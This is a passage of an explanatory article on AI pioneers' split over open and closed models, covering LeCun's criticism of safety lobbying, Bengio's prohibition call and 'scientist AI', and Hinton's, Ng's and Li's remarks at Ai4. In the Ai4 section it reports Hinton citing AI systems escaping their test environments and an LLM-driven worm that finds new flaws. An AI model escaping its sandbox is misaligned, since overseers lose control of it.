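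LeCun did not soften his views on safety after leaving Meta. He told the same audience that companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", an accusation that Amodei's statement in July contradicts. He also repeated his comparison with the printing press, and called anyone who would block the technology because they thought it dangerous "a medieval obscurantist". He no longer had an employer with an interest in open models, so his opinions are harder to attribute to Meta's business. But he now has his own company to promote, and its main selling point is that everyone else is taking the wrong approach.

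Bengio moved further in the other direction. In October 2025 he and Hinton signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, again organised by the Future of Life Institute, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. A prohibition would apply to closed laboratories as much as to open ones, which is hard to reconcile with the accusation that Bengio was helping the closed ones shut out competition.

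Bengio also founded LawZero, which is listed alongside Mila in his recent work. On a panel at Davos, he described "scientist AI", which would learn to make honest predictions, as a scientific law does, instead of imitating people. According to Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence*, the other panellists, including the computer scientists Yejin Choi and Eric Xing, agreed with him about many weaknesses of current systems, but the panel disagreed about open source.

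Bengio and LeCun therefore agree more on design than on policy. Both think that training a machine to imitate human text is the wrong foundation for a safe and very capable one, and each is working on a replacement. They disagree about what to do in case the present method produces a very capable machine before either replacement is ready. LeCun is sure that it won't, but Bengio isn't willing to rely on that.

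### Hinton at Ai4

Hinton had become more confident that machines would overtake people. In an interview with Fortune (2026), published in June, he guessed that AI would become "much more intelligent than us". He was also delighted by that morning's news of an AI result on one of Erdős's problems. He explained that in mathematics a system can propose its own conjectures, test them and learn from its failures, much as AlphaGo improved once it began to generate its own games.

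At Ai4 two months later he shared the stage with Ng and Fei-Fei Li. He expected AI to be smarter than people at everything within "the next few to 20 years", and "probably less", according to The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology's risk to jobs*. He called recent cases of AI systems escaping their test environments "scary", and described University of Toronto research on a computer worm that uses a language model. Unlike an ordinary worm, which looks for the same flaw on every machine, this one can find new flaws as it spreads. Ng acknowledged the security risks but objected to the story that AI was becoming "a separate species that could take over the world".

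According to Buntz, Hinton rejected the idea that regulation is a brake on AI, calling regulation the steering wheel instead. He also said that people like Musk and Zuckerberg should not decide how governments regulate AI. His quoted remarks covered regulation and loss of control but did not repeat his earlier demand that companies keep large models closed.

Li thought the choice between open and closed was artificial, and partly blamed journalists for it. She gave the example of nuclear physics, where scientists publish their research freely while governments tightly control uranium. Her example is a good argument against treating a whole technology as either open or closed, but it doesn't settle whether a model's weights are more like the physics papers or the uranium. Hinton had already compared them to uranium, while LeCun's comparison to the printing press put them closer to the papers.
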